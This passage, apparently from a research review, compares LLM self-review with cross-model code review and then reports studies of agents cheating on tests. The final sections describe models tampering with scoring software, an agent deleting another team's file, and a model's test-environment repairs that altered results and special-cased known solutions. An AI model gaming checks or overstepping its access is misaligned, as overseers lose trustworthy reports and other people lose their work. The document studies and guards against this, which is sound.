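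Multiple-choice tests can also create patterns that have no counterpart in code, because programs have no answer letters. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, gave 24 models 500 questions with the options in four different orders. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern in the models' correct answers followed the letter of the correct option rather than the content of the question. This pattern depended largely on one small model that answered "A" 81% of the time.

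### Self-review and review by another model

Direct comparisons on code suggest that a reviewer's accuracy matters more than whether it is a different model from the one that wrote the code. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as reviewers of their own and each other's solutions to 116 medium and hard LiveCodeBench problems. The reviewer couldn't run the code and had to return either the original program or a revised one. The table shows the percentage of returned programs that passed and how many solutions the reviewer fixed or broke.

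| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4 | 91.4 (3 fixed, 3 broken) | 82.8 (3 fixed, 13 broken) |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6 | 89.7 (26 fixed, 5 broken) | 84.5 (21 fixed, 6 broken) |

Claude's review raised GPT's score by 18 points, but GPT's review lowered Claude's by 9, which suggests that using a different model as the reviewer was not what mattered most. GPT also gained 13 points by reviewing its own work. The better mixed pair scored slightly below Claude alone and cost about twice as much per task.

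This asymmetry arises partly because Claude's first drafts included 106 correct programs and only 10 wrong ones. A review therefore raises the score only if the reviewer fixes wrong programs at more than 10.6 times the rate at which it breaks correct ones. GPT fixed 30% of the wrong programs and broke 12% of the correct ones. It probably broke more because it had to return a whole program, which let it rewrite solutions that already worked. At least one of the fixes to GPT's drafts only removed formatting that the grader couldn't read, so the gains don't all come from better algorithms.

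In a small experiment from August 2026, the blogger clementzach had GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite review solutions to a stricter version of MBPP. The fitted statistical model implies that they detected about 25% of the bugs in their own code and 32% of the bugs in the other's. (The post also gives an overall detection rate of 12.1%, which doesn't fit these figures.) But the share of programs that were wrong after review was about 19% when GPT reviewed and 23% when Gemini did, regardless of which had written the code.

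Cuadron and Gupta found a stronger effect of self-review for some models. Their three GPT reviewers accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong programs, compared with 37% to 52% of other models' wrong programs. They also rejected 14% to 34% of their own correct programs, compared with 45% to 61% of other models' correct programs. Both differences are about 30 points, so these reviewers were more lenient with their own code whether it was right or wrong. They weren't noticeably better at distinguishing correct programs from wrong ones when reviewing another model's code. Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong programs and 75% of other models', but the difference was small for most of the remaining reviewers.

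A second reviewer from another developer can still find additional errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 texts by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Ten were programs, and the rest were tutorials and presentation scripts. One review by Claude in a new session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But a single review by GPT-5.4 also found 42.7%, and two reviews by GPT-5.4 came within about 4 percentage points of the mixed pair, a difference that could be chance. The mixed pair's advantage over two Claude reviews may therefore come mostly from adding a better reviewer.

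On the ten programs alone, Claude did slightly better than GPT-5.4, with an F1 score of 40.7% compared with 37.2%. The F1 score combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that are real. Ten programs are too few to establish which model is the better reviewer, and Song's automatic method of matching findings to planted errors may also favour some reviewers. The texts and error descriptions were in Korean, while many of Claude's reviews were in English.

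### When a passed test is weaker evidence

If LLM reviewers are unreliable, tests become more important, but an agent can also pass tests by cheating. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of how often 20 models cheated across 25 scenarios. Cheating included tampering with the scoring software, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates ranging from 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a file another team was still using.

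A model's developer is a poor predictor of this behaviour. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists a rate of 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, which comes from the same company as Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rates also depend on the tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute ran each model 475 times on cybersecurity tests and found that every model tried to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* quotes rates including 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

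Cheating can make a less trustworthy model look more accurate. Suppose that honest attempts pass 80% of the time and that cheating always produces a pass. If a model cheats in 0.8% of runs, about 1% of its passes come from cheating. If it cheats in 62.8% of runs, 68% of its passes come from cheating, and its pass rate rises from 80% to 93%. Real coding tasks may offer fewer opportunities to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios.

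Cuadron and Gupta had GPT-5.6 repair faulty test environments while building their benchmark, and they accepted a repair automatically if the original developers' solutions passed all the tests. A later audit of the repaired environments found code that altered test results and code that treated the known solutions differently from others. The researchers removed all 32 flagged environments and now run the hidden tests in a separate container that the agent can't reach.
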